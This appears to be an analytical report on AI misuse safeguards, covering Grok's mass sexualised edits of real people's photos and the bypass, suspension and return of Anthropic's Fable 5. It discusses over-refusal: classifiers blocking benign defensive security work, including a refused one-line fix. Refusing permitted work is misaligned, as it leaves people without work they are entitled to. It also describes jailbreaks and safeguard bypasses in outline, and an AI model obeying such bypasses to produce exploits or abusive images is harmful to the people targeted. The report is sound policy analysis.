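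Security firms can also use these models on behalf of their clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners including IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The firm keeps access to the model itself and agrees with each client on what it may test. Safeguards depend on the work and can include logging, monitoring and human oversight.

Most verified users still don't have looser access to the strongest models. Blue members use Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, under the standard safeguards, although OpenAI says it is working on extending looser access to Astra. Independent researchers normally can't apply for Red.

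Anthropic also gives verified users access to riskier abilities through Glasswing and its Cyber Verification Program, and does not offer its Mythos models to the general public. Its threat report recommends the same approach for biology. Two of the researchers it banned were using Claude to redesign toxins and venoms, and the classifiers let most of the work through because it could lead to new painkillers as well as poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't determine intent in such cases, and that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to trusted users whose institutions it can check.

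An institutional affiliation doesn't establish a user's intent either, since the chikungunya project had real scientists and a real institute behind it. The same problem arises in cybersecurity, where one member of an extortion group claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies the group had broken into. Someone with that record could look like a good candidate for verified access, though the AI company would at least know whom to report after an identity check.

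## Two case reports: Grok's image editing and Claude Fable 5

In two incidents from 2025–26, AI companies had made opposite choices about safeguards. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had so few restrictions on images that users made millions of sexualised pictures, many of real people. Claude Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had put on any model, but the US government forced it offline three days after release because Amazon researchers had found a way around them.

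These cases give details that tests can't, such as how many people worked on safety, but both drew attention because they were exceptional. It is also hard to separate causes in them. X introduced its main restrictions on Grok within a week of each other, and nobody can know whether anyone would have misused the bypass if Fable 5 had stayed online in June 2026.

### Sexualised images on X

On 29 December 2025, X, Musk's social network, gave its users a feature for altering real photos with Grok by typing a short request. According to The Independent, the feature could remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis and pose them in sexual positions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes how children were among the people Grok undressed.

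Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could measure the problem without the company's help. Computer Weekly reported that AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. The New York Times (2026) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, each made their own estimates. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's figures.

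| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in "minimal attire" | 53%, of which 81% appeared to show women |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3.0 million |

CCDH's total is higher partly because it includes men and children, and the newspaper calls its own estimate conservative. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 4.6 million, so the sampling error in its total is only about 30,000 either way. The labels are less certain, partly because an AI system helped assign them. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* also notes that CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photos, or establish whether anyone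 had consented. Some of the three million images may therefore show invented people, or users who wanted pictures of themselves.

The figure for children rests on far fewer images. CCDH found 101 images in its sample that seemed to show sexualised children and scaled this up to about 23,300, or one every 41 seconds. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle treats the estimate as a minimum and describes all the images as child sexual abuse material, which is more than a sample labelled this way can support. Still, even 19,000 is a very large number for 11 days. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reports that 29 of the 101 were still on X on 15 January.

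### Missing and weak safeguards

Much of the detail about Grok's safeguards comes from the company's opponents. On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, including X and SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), as xAI is now called. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's claim that the developer removed industry-standard safeguards and advertised a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. Both lawsuits rely heavily on press investigations, so they do not independently confirm their findings.

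The system prompt is firmer evidence, because the company published it. According to Virginia, it told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Such instructions can reduce over-refusal when people ask questions, but they suit photo editing badly because Grok cannot check whether the person in the picture agreed. A flat rule against sexualised edits of real people's photos would remove the need to guess, and it would block little that anyone legitimately needs. That made Grok's problem much easier than filtering virology or hacking requests, where harmless and harmful ones often look the same.

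Grok did not reliably refuse to produce sexualised images of people even when users said outright that those people did not consent, according to a Reuters finding cited in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Users did not need a jailbreak to get these images, but some openly traded jailbreaks to get round the few limits Grok did have. Virginia alleges that the companies failed to deal with the jailbreaks promptly.

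Vergnolle, who has studied the case under EU law, points to the organisation behind the product. According to internal documents, Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year, by an outside estimate. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires X to assess the risks of its service, but none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. On the protection of minors, the reports mostly discussed checking users' ages and controlling what minors could access, which does nothing about adults who make sexual images of children.

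SpaceXSI told the Associated Press that sexual content involving minors is abhorrent and has no place on X or in Grok. It said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it takes action against accounts and notifies the police.

### From paid access to limits on the model

X imposed the first restriction on 9 January, 11 days after the launch, by limiting image generation through Grok to paying users. Payment makes users easier to identify but does not change what the model will generate. Virginia argues that the step "simply made that generation profitable".

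X had already restricted who could use Grok's image editing. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also introduced geoblocking to stop users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal, according to the law firm RPC's summary, *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

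Later evidence suggests the new limits were incomplete. Virginia calls X's January statements misleading because users could still make such images in Grok's separate app and on its website. Checking every finished picture wherever the image model runs would have covered those routes too. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that WIRED had found explicit fake images of well-known women still on Grok's platform. xAI then removed the links WIRED had found.

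### Investigations without a ruling

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok. Regulators elsewhere first had to establish whether their laws covered chatbots. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation on 12 January and kept it open after X announced its new measures. Digital Policy Alert reports that Ofcom concluded on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, provides search or produces pornography. Ofcom can therefore examine how X handled the images, but not how xAI built the model that made them.

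Ofcom also announced that it would audit X and Grok in February and March, using its own accounts and devices. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), reports that by October Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could see pornography on X. This fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X had corrected it. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about children's access to pornography. The part about illegal content, which includes intimate images and child abuse material, was still open in October, and Ofcom had yet to issue provisional findings. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

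The DSA has a similar gap. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that it applies to Grok as part of X, but not to standalone apps that undress people. The European Commission opened its own investigation of X in January and had not announced an outcome by 3 December. Vergnolle thinks that this case should be among the easiest for a regulator, because there is hardly any doubt that child abuse images are illegal, and that failure here would be a bad sign for disputes over disinformation or addictive design.

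A new EU rule closes part of the gap. The AI Act's ban on nudification took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against creating non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Because the ban applies to the AI system, it can cover an app with no social network attached. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before enforcing the ones it had.

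Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, and Oregon has made a similar request. Eleven months after the images appeared, the British and EU investigations had produced no rulings or fines, and the two American cases had just begun.

### Fable 5's release, suspension and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The company gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

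Researchers at Amazon bypassed those safeguards and got Fable 5 to find several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. After the US government learned of Amazon's report, it imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, wherever they lived. *AISN #75*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Center for AI Safety describes the order as the administration's first requiring an AI company to restrict access to one of its models.

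On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, and the UK AI Security Institute's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that blocking specific attacks can leave similar ones open. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for reporting further bypasses.

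When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system instead sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and tells the user. An honest user needs this notice to understand why an answer is worse than usual. Anthropic originally planned to hide the switch when users asked for help developing advanced AI models, but reversed this after an outcry from AI researchers and developers.

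### Four categories of request

After the return, Anthropic published the rules that its cybersecurity classifiers follow. They sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests, finding flaws that other available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
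| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic prohibits some activities that it concedes defenders regularly carry out, such as testing whether an attack can evade detection, because they help attackers much more than defenders. High-risk dual-use requests are part of a security professional's ordinary work. A legitimate request differs from a criminal one only in who is asking and whether the system's owner has given permission. A classifier that reads the conversation can't verify either, so companies have built verification programmes. These rules cover fraud only if it involves malware or hacking.

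Searching for flaws appears in two categories, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. This distinction is a reasonable measure of how much danger Fable 5 adds, but it is hard to apply. A request to check a program for flaws looks the same whether the flaw is obvious or would take an expert weeks to find. The boundary also moves every time another company releases a better model.

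### The safety margin

Fable 5 blocks many low-risk requests because of what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, so only those that look clearly safe get through. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin also makes jailbreaks less effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous requests score at least 0.8 for harm and the classifier blocks everything from 0.4 upwards. If a jailbreak lowers every score by 0.3, a dangerous request drops from 0.9 to 0.6, and the classifier still blocks it. A routine search for simple flaws drops from 0.5 to 0.2 and gets through. With a threshold of 0.8 and no margin, the same jailbreak would have let the dangerous request through. The drawback is that the classifier blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.4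 and 0.8.

Anthropic considers Amazon's bypass, like the routine search, to fall within the margin of work that Fable 5 blocks only as a precaution. The company distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. By the end of June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

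Companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious such a finding was, so Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational only) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on four axes.

| Axis | Question | High score | Low score |
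|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It greatly speeds up even experts | Available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | Many | One flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | One or two tries | Skilled prompting and many retries |
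| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work |

The second and third axes are easy to confuse with the first. Capability gain concerns hacking skill, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill with language models, so a jailbreak that is very hard to use could still help an expert hacker a great deal.

The scores on the four axes add up to a provisional level. Reviewers may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick remedy, but may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

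Anthropic's example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The result is CJS-0, however easy the technique is to use or obtain. The same jailbreak with the same output would have scored higher in early December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find the flaw.

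By the same reasoning, Amazon's bypass would presumably also be rated CJS-0, at least if Anthropic is right about what other models could do. The scale relies on the same argument that Anthropic mainly makes in its dispute with the government. Measuring added danger makes sense, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new hardly justifies an emergency. But the rating depends on a judgment of what the available tools can do, and the developer whose safeguard has just failed will often be the one making it. A reviewer also sees only what the person reporting the jailbreak tried, which may be less than the technique can do.

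### How dangerous was the bypass?

The case for the government starts from Anthropic's own decision that the model was too risky to release without safeguards, which is why Mythos 5 went only to selected partners. The Center for AI Safety argues that if people can easily get past the safeguards, Fable 5 carries some of the same risk, and that a government might well intervene against another technology that posed a comparable threat. On 12 June the government knew that Amazon had got past the safeguards within three days of the release, but it could not yet be sure how much further the technique would go.

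Anthropic responded that three less capable models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws in its tests. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of the exploit. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

This is good evidence that the particular results in Amazon's report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique. Finding out whether the bypass could expose abilities that weaker models lack would require trying it on flaws that only the strongest models can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its account does not include an experiment of that kind. The account also leaves out how the weaker models were given their task, which matters because a model that has been pointed to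 the right part of a program has an easier job than one that has to search all of it.

Anthropic reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, also attributes this verdict to Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily check it, because officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. Even if the verdict is right, the main question remains open, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still have one serious hole.

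On the public evidence, the suspension looks out of proportion to what Amazon found. Defenders worldwide lost the model for 19 days, while weaker models that could find the same flaws stayed available. Infosecurity Magazine, which also published Poireault's report, said security experts were urging the government to lift the ban by 15 June. But nearly all the evidence about the bypass comes from Anthropic, and the government, which had three days' notice, had less of it than is public now.

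The remedy was also odd, because Fable 5 now passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. If the bypass was harmless, the new classifier prevents little harm and mainly affects people doing ordinary work.

### Blocked defensive work

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It promised to refine the classifier but did not say how often customers should expect these interruptions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had found the model too restrictive even before the suspension.

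Bianco, of Cisco's threat research group Talos, calls such interruptions a "safety penalty". *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) argues that security teams lose time whenever a model refuses to analyze malware or explain an exploit, while attackers choose a model that does not refuse. Its main example is Hugging Face's response to the break-in by OpenAI's models in July. The company's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and having to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the response. Most companies could not have switched so quickly, because hosting such models is Hugging Face's business.

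Bianco does not name the model that refused, so the incident is not evidence about Fable 5 in particular. Bianco does name Fable as an example of a new model with stronger hacking skills and tighter restrictions, and argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. The essay recommends recording how often a model refuses and keeping a less restricted one in reserve. That is sensible for any team that may need help during an attack, whatever the exact size of the gap.

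Anthropic's published rules allow much of this work. They list analysing malware and responding to break-ins as benign, so if Fable 5 blocks either, the classifier has made a mistake. The block on writing exploits is intentional. A better classifier would help with the mistaken blocks, but exploit writing would still be blocked.

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer's blog post from November, describes both. The engineer asked Claude Code to look for simple security problems in a product he was responsible for. It found one that needed a one-line repair and began the repair, but the safeguards stopped it. Repairing a flaw that someone has already identified is also on the benign list. The post doesn't say which Claude model was involved, so the block may not have come from Fable 5's classifier.

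The engineer's other complaint was about his attempt to find out whether criminals could adapt published attack code to his service. Claude sent him to an older model, which also resisted. Testing this means developing an exploit, which Anthropic blocks by design for users it has not verified. He could have applied for an exemption, but he would have had to wait several working days, show an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. He instead used GLM 5.3 on a European host. The model proved that the flaw was real, fixed it and checked the fix.

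This is one angry account, and nobody else has checked it. But GPT-6 Astra, under its ordinary safeguards, also failed nearly all tasks that required proof of a flaw, so the problem is not limited to one engineer or one company. Anthropic has since narrowed Fable 5's biology rules, but it has said it will keep blocking high-risk cybersecurity work until it can better recognise legitimate defenders.
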